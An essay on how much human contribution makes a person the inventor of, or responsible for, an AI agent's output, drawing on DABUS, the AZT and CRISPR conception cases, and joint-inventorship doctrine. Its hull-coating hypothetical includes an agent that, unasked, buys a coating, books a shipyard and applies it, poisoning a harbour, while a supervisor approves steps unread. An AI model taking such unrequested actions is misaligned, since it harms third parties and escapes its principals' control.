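# What human contribution should count as real control over an AI agent's outcomes

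## Who answers for work an AI agent did

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out many of the steps towards it. People want credit when an agent produces something valuable, and somebody has to answer for any damage it does. The candidates often played only a small part in the work, such as the person who typed the request, the person who was meant to be watching, or the person whose name went on a form. The question of how much they must have done for the result to count as theirs arises in patent law, copyright, accident law and moral philosophy. Patent lawyers have worked on it in great detail, and their best-known dispute about AI concerns a developer who said he had not conceived the inventions he wanted to patent.

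### The DABUS applications

In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, an American who builds AI systems, applied to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) for two patents, on a flashing emergency beacon and a fractal-shaped food container. He named his program DABUS, the "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", as the inventor of both. In the space for the inventor's surname, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. US law requires a sworn statement from the inventor, so Thaler supplied one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document that purported to transfer its rights to him. He maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception (roughly, the forming of the complete idea in an inventor's mind) of either invention, and that any skilled person could have built them from DABUS's output.

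The account of how DABUS did this comes from Thaler's own side. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), a survey by the UN's intellectual property agency, takes it from a book chapter by Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who argued Thaler's US appeal. According to Abbott, DABUS has two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. After training, the first network disturbs its own connections and so produces distorted variations on its training material. The second compares these with the training material, picks out the new ones, and scores how well they would perform. It can also turn the disturbance up or down. Supposedly, DABUS had a general instruction to look out for things that could prevent death, but nobody told it to design an emergency light. It combined a new way of flashing with the need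 to attract attention.

The US courts never tested Thaler's version of the facts. The patent office chose not to dispute it, and the appeal judges took it as given. In a 2021 position statement that WIPO summarises, Josef Drexl and colleagues complained that an Australian judge had also relied on unverified assumptions about what DABUS could do. The case is therefore poor evidence that a machine invented something, though it is good evidence of how courts respond to that claim.

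The USPTO treated both applications as incomplete because neither named a valid inventor, and a district court agreed in 2021. On appeal, in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), three judges of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patents, held that an inventor must be a human being. They relied almost entirely on the wording of the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, and the Supreme Court had already held, in a case about a different statute, that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", not "itself". Inventors must swear that they believe they are the original inventor, and the judges found nothing in the record to show that an AI system can form beliefs, though they did not decide whether it can. Thaler argued that the Act offers patents to "whoever" invents, a word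 that also covers companies. The judges answered that whoever invents must still fit the definition of an inventor. They called his argument that such patents would encourage innovation speculative. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2023.

The ruling settled what kind of being can be an inventor but left open how much a person has to do to become one. The judges said they were not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with the assistance of AI, and because Thaler had disclaimed any part in the conception, they never had to ask whether he was the inventor himself. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) later put AI systems in the same class as laboratory equipment and research databases, and directed examiners to ask whether the person using them conceived the invention.

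Most other countries also refused to accept the machine as an inventor. The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023 and said that owning an AI system does not give anyone the right to patent what it generates. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026, as the Japanese organisation SOFTIC reported. India's patent office refused him the same year and held that owning the system, its code or its hardware does not make someone the inventor, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (*India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision*, 2026). An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the ruling the next year. South Africa granted a patent, but the US Congressional Research Service repeats the point that South African law neither defines "inventor" nor requires a substantive examination.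 Thaler also lost a parallel campaign in copyright, which ended when the US Supreme Court refused to hear his case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Thaler then named himself as the inventor, with mixed results. A Swiss court held in June 2025 that he qualified because he had trained and used DABUS, recognised its output as a patentable invention and submitted it. Germany's Federal Patent Court had already accepted a form describing him as the person who caused DABUS to generate the invention. The British office refused because its own file showed that he had never believed himself to be the inventor, and a court upheld the refusal in 2025. The European Patent Office rejected forms that named him but credited DABUS with conceiving the invention, and its Board of Appeal dismissed his appeal in February 2026. Thaler's part in the invention was the same in every case, but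 the British and European refusals were based on contradictions in what he had told the offices. Of these bodies, the Swiss court therefore went furthest in weighing what he had done.

### Agents, prompts and supervision

DABUS, as its maker described it, generated ideas, but the agents now in use also act. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, compare agents with image generators. Nobody can predict which picture an image generator will produce, but it will always respond to a request with a picture. An agent's actions vary as well as its output. Their example is OpenAI's DeepResearch, which plans an investigation, selects sources, weighs those that conflict and decides how to structure the report, while the user decides why the research is needed and how to use it. Two people who ask it about climate policy may get quite different reports, one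 based on econometrics and the other on political feasibility, because the agent came across different journals. It may also use sources other than the ones the user specified.

A person can influence an AI agent's work by prompting it or by supervising it. Prompting means giving the agent instructions, which can range from a brief request to several pages of method. The agent fills in whatever the instructions leave out. Supervising means following the work as it happens, which can include reading the agent's reports, checking and correcting them, refusing permission for a step, or stopping the work entirely. A person can write a careful prompt without supervising the work, or supervise work that someone else requested. Supervision is usually recorded through an "approve" button, which a person can press without paying any attention to the work.

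WIPO points out that different people may identify the technical problem, design the algorithm, choose the training data, run the trained model and check the output. It also sets out a range of ways to divide inventive work between humans and AI. At one end, people invent unaided. Next, AI assists a human inventor, then both contribute substantially to the idea, then the AI supplies the idea and the human does supporting work such as routine experiments. At the far end, the AI acts without a human even telling it to start.

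Mukherjee and Chang doubt that anyone can reliably place a piece of work on such a range. They think the contributions of person and agent become so entangled that in many cases nobody can separate them afterwards, and that the law may therefore have to treat the two as equivalent for practical reasons. If that were always true, there would be no point in asking what a person contributed, but the claim is least convincing where somebody kept a record. Sterne Kessler, a US law firm, advised companies in June 2026 to have scientists write down the problem, the constraints and the result they expect before they turn to the AI, and then document how they chose among its answers. Such records don't measure the value of a contribution, but they can show who proposed what. The firm also warns that an opponent might use a very detailed log of prompts against the inventor, which suggests that these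 logs can be informative.

### Patents, claims and inventors

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. The Congressional Research Service's *Patent Law* explains that the US Constitution authorises Congress to grant patents to inventors to encourage innovation. Each patent contains numbered sentences, called claims, that define what it protects. For example, the first claim in a patent on a new paint might cover a mixture of two substances in stated proportions, and the second might cover a way of spraying that mixture onto steel.

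Inventorship is decided separately for each claim in a patent. The engineer who worked out the spraying may be an inventor of the second claim and have no part in the first. Being the inventor is also different from being the owner, the employer or the applicant. A company can own patents, but under US law it cannot be an inventor; the rights start with a human inventor and are then transferred to the company. This is why Thaler needed a document transferring the rights from DABUS to himself. The document didn't help him, because if a claimed invention has no human inventor, nobody holds any rights to transfer.

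### Causing, controlling, deserving and paying

Suppose a dispatcher at a courier firm sends a driver across town, and the driver hits a cyclist while looking at a phone. The dispatcher's order helped cause the accident, since without it the van would have been somewhere else. The driver had control, because he could have looked up and braked, and he also deserves the blame. Yet the firm will probably pay, because employers are commonly liable for their employees' careless driving at work even when no manager did anything wrong. Being liable means owing compensation by law, whether or not one deserves blame.

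Similarly, a person can help cause an outcome and have the power to prevent it without deserving credit for the work. A donor who pays for a laboratory helps cause its scientists' discoveries and may have the power to shut it down, but has not made those discoveries.

When an AI agent takes the driver's place, the person who had control and deserved the blame is gone. An agent cannot pay damages, and blaming it helps nobody. People may be tempted to put all the responsibility on whichever human was nearest, or to hold nobody responsible. Air Canada attempted something like the latter when it argued, unsuccessfully, that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity. A company facing a lawsuit has an obvious motive to say that a machine acted alone, as Thaler did when he hoped to get a patent. JD Supra's *Intellectual Property Report* (2026) links Air Canada's argument to a California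 statute, Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under the statute, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Losing that defense does not mean that the defendant controlled the system or deserves blame for what it did.

### Earning the name or being given it

Lawmakers can choose who answers for a result in two ways. A substantive-contribution test credits or blames people only for what they did to bring the result about, so if nobody did enough, nobody is credited or blamed. Nominal designation names someone as inventor, author or responsible party regardless of what that person contributed. Sterne Kessler describes a laboratory platform that proposes experiments, runs them with robots, learns from the results and finds an enzyme mutation that raises activity twentyfold, while the only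 human involved presses "start" and reviews the answer at the end. As the firm reads current US law, which tests for contribution, this invention may have no inventor and so no patent, and naming someone who did not conceive it would only add a second defect. Under nominal designation, that person's name would be enough. An unearned name can be hard to detect from the outside, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the actual inventors. Designation ensures that somebody answers for a useful invention or an injury even when nobody would pass a contribution test, but the name may not show who did the work.

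### Five people and a hull coating

A shipping company wants a coating that keeps barnacles and algae off ship hulls, and it gives the job to an AI agent with access to chemical databases, simulation software and a purchasing account. The agent searches the literature, works out several hundred candidate formulas, ranks them and recommends one, which the company wants to patent. Five people have some connection with the work.

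- A types the goal, a coating that keeps growth off hulls, and nothing else.
- B types the goal and also the chemical route: bind a repellent compound to a silicone base. B leaves it to the agent to find the compound and the proportions.
- C takes forty of the agent's candidates, tests them on steel panels in seawater, and alters the composition of one.
- D has the job of supervising. The agent asks for approval at every step, and D approves every step without reading the request.
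- E does nothing at all, but the company puts E's name on the form.

They may all have worked on the same coating, or each may have been the only human connected with a separate one, and the answers may differ between the two cases.

In a second version, the agent not only recommends the coating but also orders a batch, books a shipyard and has the yard apply it to a ship. While the ship is at its berth, the repellent compound seeps into the water and poisons the harbour. Nobody asked the agent to buy or apply anything, or told it not to. A, B and C did the same things as before. D approved the order and the shipyard booking without reading them, as with everything else. This time, E's name is on the form that identifies the person responsible for the agent.

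## Conception: having the solution, not only the goal

Under US patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, even if other people built it, tested it or paid for it. Courts now use the definition of conception from the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a dispute over the AIDS drug AZT. To conceive an invention is to form in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" as people will later use it. The wording goes back to an 1890 patent treatise.

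### What the inventor must have in mind

The judges explained that an idea is definite and permanent when the inventor has settled on a particular solution to the problem. A general goal or even a promising research plan is not enough. The idea must also be complete, meaning it includes every feature of the claim. For example, if a claim to a paint states the proportions of its two substances, someone who thought of the substances but not the proportions has not conceived that paint.

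Judges consider conception complete once a person with ordinary skill in the field could carry out the idea without extensive research or experimentation. Patent lawyers call the remaining work reduction to practice, which means building or testing the invention, or describing it fully enough in a patent application. An inventor can leave the building and testing to somebody else.

An inventor need not know that the invention will work, or even have a good reason for trying it. The judges relied on *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), in which the court held that a chemist's reasons for including a certain compound were irrelevant because he had thought of the method in definite terms. A lucky guess can therefore be a conception if it is specific enough, but good reasons to hope for a solution are not enough without a specific idea of what it is.

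Since nobody can look into an inventor's mind, courts want evidence from the time, preferably a document that would enable a skilled person to make the invention. The document serves only as proof that the idea existed.

### AZT

In mid-1984 scientists identified HIV as the cause of AIDS, and the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began screening compounds for a treatment. It used two viruses that infect mice because it did not work with live HIV. On 29 October Janet Rideout, one of its scientists, picked AZT and several other compounds for testing. AZT acted strongly on both viruses at low concentrations, and on 5 December Rideout and four colleagues met to discuss patenting it as an AIDS treatment.

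Burroughs Wellcome could not test drugs against live HIV. Samuel Broder's team at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, could do so in a line of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. On 4 February 1985 the company sent Broder a sample of AZT labelled only "Compound S". By 6 February the company had drafted a patent application. Broder's colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya ran the test in mid-February, and on 20 February Broder telephoned the company to say that Compound S was active against HIV. Burroughs Wellcome filed its application in the United Kingdom on 16 March.

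The order of these events became important in 1991, when Barr Laboratories wanted to sell a generic version of the drug. Barr argued that Broder and Mitsuya were joint inventors, which would give the US government a share in the patents. Barr had already obtained a licence from the government. Novopharm, another generic manufacturer, made a similar argument. Both manufacturers said that the mouse viruses were poor predictors of what a drug would do to HIV, so Burroughs Wellcome's scientists could only hope the drug would work until Broder telephoned with his results.

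The Federal Circuit rejected this argument for five of the six patents, which covered AZT preparations and their use in treating AIDS and HIV infection. By 6 February the company's scientists could name the compound, and chemists already knew its structure and how to make it. The scientists' draft explained how to turn it into a medicine and give it to patients, in doses that matched those regulators later approved. Barr and Novopharm conceded that a skilled person could have followed the draft. The judges held that it did not matter whether the scientists believed AZT would work. They accepted that Broder and Mitsuya had used considerable skill in their tests, and that very few others could have interpreted the results. But the tests were brief and confirmed an idea that was already complete, so the judges credited them to the company.

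The sixth patent covered using AZT to increase the number of T-cells in a person with HIV. Nothing in the record showed that Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had thought of this before 23 July 1985, when Broder reported that patients' T-cell counts could rise. They knew that HIV destroys T-cells, and the draft plan for the first patient study included monitoring the counts, so they may well have expected a recovery. But Broder testified that nobody knew whether T-cells could recover. An earlier drug, suramin, had shown some activity against HIV without raising the counts. The judges sent this patent back to the lower court. The company argued that the increase was an obvious consequence of the treatment, but the judges said they had to ask what the inventors actually had in mind, not what a skilled person could have worked out.

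Judge Alan Lourie disagreed about the sixth patent. He considered the rise in T-cells an inevitable result of treating HIV with AZT, and compared the majority's approach to calling the use of aspirin for pain one invention and the way aspirin relieves pain another. The majority replied that neither side had asked the court to decide whether the sixth patent covered a separate invention, so it had to assume that it did. On that assumption the majority's position is sound, because each claim needs its own conception, and someone can conceive a treatment without conceiving a second thing that it does.

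### Suggesting a result

The rule against crediting a bare goal is older than the AZT case. In *Ex parte Smernoff*, a 1982 decision, the patent office's appeal board said that a person who suggests a result but not the means of accomplishing it is not a joint inventor. The office's manual for examiners quotes the decision in a part reproduced by BlueIron IP, a patent consultancy. The same part includes a 2003 ruling that general knowledge of how a group of complex chemicals is likely to behave in the body does not make someone the inventor of a specific compound in the group.

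Lawyers also cite the U.S. Claims Court's *Garrett Corporation v. United States* (1970) for this rule. The case concerned inflatable life rafts that the US government had bought from a manufacturer other than Garrett. One of the patents covered a boarding ramp, and some of its claims added a pocket at the far end that filled with water when somebody climbed on, steadying the raft. The government challenged two of those claims under the Patent Act's section on joint inventors, among other grounds. The court upheld one of them, which specified that the openings to the pocket sat above the waterline when the ramp was empty. Even for a simple device, stating the goal can fall far short of describing the solution. "Make the raft easier to board without tipping it over" is a sensible request, but it doesn't specify the beams, pocket or openings.

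Goals can be more or less specific, and a sufficiently specific goal starts to look like a solution. "Treat AIDS" is a goal, and "treat AIDS by stopping the virus from multiplying" is a narrower goal that already excludes many approaches. "Treat AIDS with AZT" is a solution to both, but a chemist who needs a cheaper way to make AZT still has a problem to solve. The wording of the patent claim determines where the solution starts, because it lists the features the inventor must have had in mind.

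### When conception has to wait for success

Sometimes nobody can form the complete idea until an experiment succeeds. Patent lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. In *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), two parties each claimed to be the first to have thought of using certain known compounds as insecticides. The court found that before the tests of one compound succeeded, both sides had only the thought that it might kill insects, and neither knew which insects it might kill or how to apply it.

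The leading modern examples are *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) and *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), which concerned the genes for two human proteins, erythropoietin and beta-interferon. The Federal Circuit explained in the AZT case that conceiving a chemical substance requires knowing its structure and a workable way of making it. A gene's structure is its sequence of chemical letters. The rival scientists knew which protein they wanted the gene to produce and had ideas about how to find the gene, but none knew the sequence until the experiments revealed it. In *Amgen*, other researchers had tried the suggested strategy and failed, which was further evidence that it was not yet an invention.

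Barr and Novopharm wanted the court to read these cases as a general rule that in an unpredictable science there is no conception until the inventor has good grounds to expect success. The judges refused. AIDS research was highly unpredictable in 1985, but AZT's structure was already written down, whereas in the gene cases the idea itself was incomplete. Later failures can therefore be evidence that an idea was never settled, particularly if the inventor keeps changing it. Lourie objected even to this, arguing that later laboratory results cannot make an earlier idea less complete. His view is tidier, but the majority's is easier to apply, since later experiments are often the best evidence of how much the inventor had left open.

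A person who tells an AI agent to find a molecule with a certain effect is in a similar position to the scientists in *Amgen* before they had the sequence. The person can describe what the molecule should do, but not what it is.

### CRISPR and the inventors' doubts

A long dispute over CRISPR centered on how much doubt an inventor can have. CRISPR is a system that bacteria use to cut up the DNA of viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes. The dispute was between a group that included the University of California, with the scientists Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Martin Jinek, and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, with Feng Zhang. Both sides claimed a version that works in eukaryotic cells, the kind found in animals and plants. In this version, a single strand of RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to the right place in the DNA, and Cas9 cuts it.

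Jinek drew the system in a notebook on 1 March 2012, with the label "target DNA in mammalian cell". In June the California group published experiments in which it cut DNA in a test tube. Zhang learned of the single-strand design on 26 June and began planning tests in cells. On 5 October he submitted a paper reporting success. The California group's tests in human cells and fish embryos showed some promising signs in August and then failed repeatedly. On 11 October Doudna called the latest results "disappointing" and wondered whether the guide RNA's design was at fault. The group reported success in human cells at the end of that month.

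The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's internal court, ruled for Broad in 2022. It decided that the California scientists had not conceived the invention before 5 October, relying heavily on emails in which they expressed doubt. The Federal Circuit set that part of the ruling aside in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025). The court held that the board had confused conception with reduction to practice by requiring the scientists to know that the system would work. Their doubts mattered only if they had led to substantive changes to the original idea. The court also held that the board should have considered whether a person of ordinary skill could have got the system working, whether other laboratories had done so by routine methods, and whether the California scientists had described such methods at the time.

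The judges had to reconcile this with *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), in which the same court had ruled that a scientist had not conceived his invention, a method for having yeast produce a viral protein and assemble it into particles. He had claimed the assembly, but no yeast had ever done it, and he had only a "bare hope" that it would. The judges distinguished the cases on the ground that Hitzeman had claimed the result of a biological process, while the CRISPR claims covered a system that functions in cells. The distinction is very fine, because a system that edits DNA in a cell is hard to describe without mentioning the result. *A "Bare Hope of A Result"* (Sherkow, 2025) called the CRISPR decision self-contradictory and in tension with the doctrine of conception.

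When the case returned to the board, Broad won again. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Decision on Priority* (26 March 2026) accepts that an inventor can have doubts, but the board found that the California scientists were still redesigning important parts of the system in October 2012. They were considering different versions of the guide RNA and of Cas9, and trying several vectors, the pieces of DNA that carry instructions into a cell. On 24 October, after Zhang had submitted his paper, Doudna wrote that the problem was with the RNA and that the group was working on several fixes.

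California had a good reply. By 28 May it had designed the guide-RNA vector it eventually used successfully, and it had never stopped using that vector. It said it had also planned the one later change to Cas9. The board answered that the group had also been trying other vectors and had not settled on a combination. If the board is right, a person can have the correct answer on a list of possibilities and still not have conceived it. The Burroughs Wellcome scientists had also sent Broder several compounds, but they had already written a patent application for one of them.

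California took the success reported by five outside laboratories, including Zhang's, in the second half of 2012 as proof that only routine work remained. The board disagreed because these groups were exceptionally capable, some of them claimed the same invention themselves, and at least two had used a longer guide RNA than California's. Meanwhile, experienced researchers working with California on zebrafish and worms had failed. California pointed out that one of the outside laboratories had succeeded without lengthening the guide RNA. The board acknowledged that there might be several ways to succeed, but still found that an ordinary researcher with a doctorate would have needed more instruction than California had provided.

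The board had ruled without an oral hearing, and the patent lawyer Kevin Noonan, in *The Decision on Priority* (2026), saw little sign that it had taken the appeal court's criticism seriously. The board's answer to who conceived CRISPR editing in cells is open to argument, but both the board and the appeal court tested for conception by asking whether the inventors had a definite idea that needed only ordinary skill to carry out.

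Contests over who invented first are dying out. *One Battle After Another*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Knobbe Martens, explains that patent applications under the rules that took effect in 2013 get their priority from the filing date. But conception still determines who the inventor of a claim is, whenever the application was filed.

### The argument against the person who states a goal

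Someone who gives an AI agent only a goal seems to conceive nothing. The argument has four premises:

1. To conceive an invention, a person must have a definite idea of every feature in the claim, settled enough that only ordinary skill is needed to carry it out.
2. The claim lists the features of a solution. For a hull coating, these might be a repellent compound, a silicone base and their proportions.
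3. A person who states only the goal has none of these features in mind.
4. The agent's work does not put them there, at least until the person reads the result.

It follows that the person has not conceived the coating when typing the request, or at any time before reading the answer.

The AZT ruling directly supports the first premise. The second is hard to attack by writing the claim as broadly as the goal, so that it covers any coating that keeps barnacles off a hull. Under *Hitzeman*, claiming a result does not supply a way of reaching it. In *Meitzner v. Corte* (1969), which the Patent Trial and Appeal Board quoted in the CRISPR case, the court described an idea that still needed extensive research as "a statement of a problem, but not an inventive conception".

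The ordinary-skill test measures whether an idea is complete, so a person must have an idea before the test can apply. If every chemist has an AI agent, using one may become an ordinary skill, and somebody who types a goal could argue that only ordinary work remains. But that person cannot claim to have had a formula in mind merely because an agent could easily have found it. The judges in the AZT case similarly refused to credit the company with an increase in T-cells merely because a skilled person might have predicted it. If any chemist with an agent would have found the formula, the patent office may also refuse the patent on the separate ground that the invention was obvious.

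### The agent as a tool

One objection to the fourth premise is that an agent is only a tool. Nobody says that a chemist's calculator found the answer, so perhaps whatever an agent produces likewise belongs to its user.

The USPTO came close to this view in its November 2025 guidance, which described AI systems as instruments that may "provide services and generate ideas" but remain tools of the human inventor. To support this, it quoted cases in which courts had allowed inventors to use other people's services, ideas and help. One was a 1971 Fifth Circuit decision in which an inventor named Hobbs sought compensation for the government's use of his patented valves. Another was the Supreme Court's 1853 decision on Samuel Morse's telegraph, which held that Morse's rights as an inventor were not diminished because he had asked the best experts he could find for information.

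The USPTO still requires someone who works alone with AI to meet the same standard of conception as any other inventor, so using the tool does not automatically make that person the inventor. In the same document, the USPTO withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had applied a test for joint inventors, the Pannu factors, to people working with AI. It reasoned that a person and a machine cannot be joint inventors, so the test does not apply when only one human is involved.

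Calling the agent a tool rules it out as the inventor, but does not make the user the inventor. Morse could take advice and still be the inventor because he used it in an invention he had conceived. A person who has only a goal has not conceived an invention to which an agent could contribute.

The objection is stronger where the person has already done the inventive part. If a chemist has chosen the repellent compound and the base, and asks an agent to calculate the proportions by a standard method, the agent's work takes only the ordinary skill of a competent assistant. The chemist may therefore have conceived the coating before the agent began.

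The USPTO's guidance tells examiners how to apply the law, but it does not bind the courts. In the CRISPR case, the Federal Circuit repeated that conception and inventorship are ultimately questions of law, which it decides afresh, though it defers more to the USPTO on the underlying facts. A judge could accept everything the USPTO wrote about conception and reject its comparison of AI agents with laboratory equipment, or the reverse.

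### Reading the answer

Suppose the agent recommends a coating and the person who asked for it reads the report carefully. This person now knows the compound, the base and the proportions, and could explain them to any chemist. Making the coating would take only ordinary skill. If an AI system has no mind in which to conceive anything, this person may be the first to have the complete idea in mind. The USPTO's wording seems to support calling this conception, because the test is whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", and a careful reader has that knowledge.

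When someone claims an idea they were given, the usual response is to allege derivation. The party alleging it must prove that it conceived the invention first and communicated it to the other party, who then cannot claim to be the inventor. California alleged this against Broad, saying that Zhang had received its guide-RNA design from Luciano Marraffini, who had seen the California group's paper as a peer reviewer. Broad said that Marraffini had learned of the design at a conference. California lost because it could not show that it had conceived the invention before Broad, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

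That outcome exposes a gap when the source is a machine. Derivation requires that someone else conceived the invention, so if an agent cannot conceive, nobody can strictly derive an invention from it. The person reading the coating report has not taken anything from another inventor.

The originality requirement goes further, because it applies even when there is no victim. Until a reform took effect in 2013, the Patent Act expressly refused a patent to anyone who had not personally invented the subject matter. Congress dropped that clause but kept the inventor's oath and the definition of an inventor under which Thaler lost. Conception means forming an idea, which is a different mental act from understanding a finished one. A student who reads a patent may understand every word and could perhaps improve on it, but has not invented what it describes. Reading an agent's report takes the same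 kind of understanding, even though no human invented the solution earlier.

Accidental discovery is a harder case for this answer. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, opened a gas cylinder that seemed empty and found a white powder inside. He had not planned to make the material, now sold as Teflon, but he received the patent. If an AI system is merely laboratory equipment, the person who finds a formula in its output might seem to be in the same position as Plunkett.

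Recognising a result is part of inventing. In the CRISPR case, one fish embryo out of about thirty had shown the expected change, but the board gave California no credit for what it called, at best, an unrecognised success. That does not show that recognition is enough by itself. Plunkett found a powder in his cylinder and had to work out what it was, what it could do and how to make more of it. An agent that recommends a hull coating has already stated the composition and the use, which leaves the reader very little to recognise. If the agent instead returned unexplained measurements and a chemist saw a useful coating in them, the chemist's contribution would be much closer to Plunkett's.

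In *In re Beineke* (2012), the Federal Circuit denied plant patents to a man who had found two remarkable old oak trees and had them reproduced. According to the USPTO's summary of the rule, an inventor must contribute to a plant's creation as well as appreciate its uniqueness and reproduce it. The office applies this rule to plants that people develop with the help of AI. Plant patents have their own section of the Patent Act, so the case does not decide the matter for coatings or drugs, but the court rejected the idea that a person invents something by being the first to see its value.

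No US appeal court has yet ruled on whether a person who read an agent's solution can claim to have conceived it. The Swiss court that accepted Thaler as an inventor counted his recognition of the output in his favour, along with his training and use of the system. Under the US definition, the better view is that reading a solution is not conception. The strongest argument for the reader is that nobody else has a better claim. That may justify legislation giving the reader some kind of right, but it does not show that the reader formed the idea.

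### The five people and the coating

- A, who typed only the goal, did not conceive the coating. Reading the recommendation afterwards probably does not change this.
- B, who also specified a repellent compound bound to a silicone base, may have conceived a broad claim to that combination if an ordinary chemist could have chosen a suitable compound without much research. B did not conceive the particular formula, which the agent had to pick from several hundred candidates.
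- C has the best case, but only for the altered composition. If C decided on the change and had the whole new formula in mind, C probably conceived a claim that includes the change. C's tests of the other thirty-nine candidates do not make C their inventor.
- D approved every step without reading the requests and had no idea of the coating at all, so D conceived nothing.
- E did nothing except appear on the form, and conceived nothing either.

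## Joint inventorship: how large a contribution must be

The AZT ruling describes inventors who had the complete invention in mind. But many inventions come from several people, none of whom thought of all of it, and US patent law lets them apply together as joint inventors. They need not have worked in the same place or at the same time, or contributed equally. Contributing to a single claim is enough if the contribution is significant. Someone who gives detailed instructions to an AI agent also supplies part of a solution and leaves the rest to the agent, so the cases on joint inventors are the obvious place to look for how large the person's part must be.

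### The lens and the three factors

Courts take their test from the Federal Circuit's *Pannu v. Iolab Corp* (1998), a case about the plastic lenses that surgeons implant after removing a cataract. The lenses of the time had supporting arms with pointed ends that tended to snag eye tissue. Jaswant Pannu, a doctor, put a ring at the end of each arm and applied for a patent in April 1980. That October he met William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer, who suggested making the lens from a single piece of plastic. Pannu then filed a second application, for a one-piece lens, and named only himself as inventor. When he later sued another manufacturer, Iolab, for infringement, Iolab replied that the patent was invalid because it did not name Link as an inventor.

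The trial judge would not let the jury consider this. The Federal Circuit said that he should have, and set out what a joint inventor must do:

1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
3. do more than explain to the real inventors what people in the field already know.

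Lawyers call these the Pannu factors, and a person must meet all of them to be a joint inventor. The first factor does not cover everyone who builds or tests something, because the court took the factor's wording from a case about inventions that nobody can conceive until an experiment succeeds.

After a second trial, District Judge Ferguson held in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* that no reasonable jury could find Link to be an inventor, even though the main claim required a one-piece lens and Link had proposed one. An earlier patent already described a one-piece lens, and Link's company was already making one, so he had only told Pannu about the current state of manufacturing. The invention was meant to prevent snagging, and one-piece construction did not help with that. Ferguson added that the two men had met to discuss a licence and had not been working together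 on any problem.

Ferguson had other reasons to be suspicious. The company's former marketing director testified that it had called Link a co-inventor as part of a "hardball" strategy to make Pannu sign a licence. Link said that his company's polishing method had made flexible one-piece lenses possible for the first time, which sounds like more than common knowledge. But Pannu had claimed a lens that resisted snagging, not a method of polishing it. On this reasoning, a person can supply a feature that the claim requires and still not be an inventor.

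### Contributions that counted, and one that didn't

Earlier the same year, a person omitted from a patent had won in the Federal Circuit's *Ethicon, Inc. v. United States Surgical Corporation* (1998). The case concerned a safer trocar, the spike that surgeons push through the wall of the abdomen to make an opening for cameras and instruments. When the wall gives way, the blade can shoot forward and injure an organ. InBae Yoon, a doctor with numerous patents, wanted to prevent this. In 1980 he met Young Jae Choi, an electronics technician without a degree, and asked him to help. Choi worked with Yoon for about eighteen months without pay and left because he believed that Yoon found his work unsatisfactory. The year Choi left, Yoon applied for a patent without telling him, and received one with fifty-five claims.

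Yoon's licensee later sued U.S. Surgical over the patent. U.S. Surgical found Choi and obtained a licence from him, and the courts held that he was a joint inventor of two of the claims. Choi had thought of running Yoon's blunt rod, which was meant to shield the organs, through the shaft and out of a hole in the blade. He had also designed one of two catches that hold the blade in place until it springs back, which was Yoon's idea. As a joint inventor, Choi was a part-owner of the patent, and the courts dismissed the lawsuit because he had not consented to it.

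In both claims Yoon had the general idea and Choi made part of it specific. If the agent in the hull-coating example were a human chemist, it would be in Choi's position and B would be in Yoon's, and both might well be inventors. Under the court's reasoning, however, Choi would have lost the second claim if Yoon had shown that the catch was merely a way of carrying out his own broader idea.

A contribution can also come well before the invention. The Federal Circuit's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute v. Ono Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2020) concerned cancer treatments that use antibodies to block PD-1, a receptor on immune cells, or PD-L1, a molecule that binds to it. Tumour cells that carry PD-L1 can hide from the immune system. Tasuku Honjo of Kyoto University discovered PD-1 and shared information with Gordon Freeman and Clive Wood until about 2001. In 2002 he applied for a patent without naming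 them as inventors. Freeman and Wood had not thought of treating tumours with these antibodies, but they had discovered that PD-1 and PD-L1 together inhibit the immune response and that human tumours carry PD-L1.

The judges agreed that Freeman and Wood belonged on six of Honjo's patents. The patent news site IPWatchdog (2020) quotes them as saying that joint inventors "need not contribute to all aspects of a conception". They also said the arguments against the two men would require an unnecessarily high standard.

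*HIP v. Hormel* (2023) concerned a patented method of precooking bacon. The Federal Circuit found that the suggestion to preheat the bacon in an infrared oven was insignificant compared with the whole invention. Hormel's patent described that oven only once, as an alternative to a microwave, and only one claim included it. Because failing one factor is enough to rule out joint inventorship, the court did not consider the others.

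Choi's hole in the blade and Link's one-piece lens were both simple design ideas included in a claim, and time and effort did not decide either case. The hole was part of how the trocar protected the patient, while making the lens in one piece had little to do with snagging.

### One person and a machine

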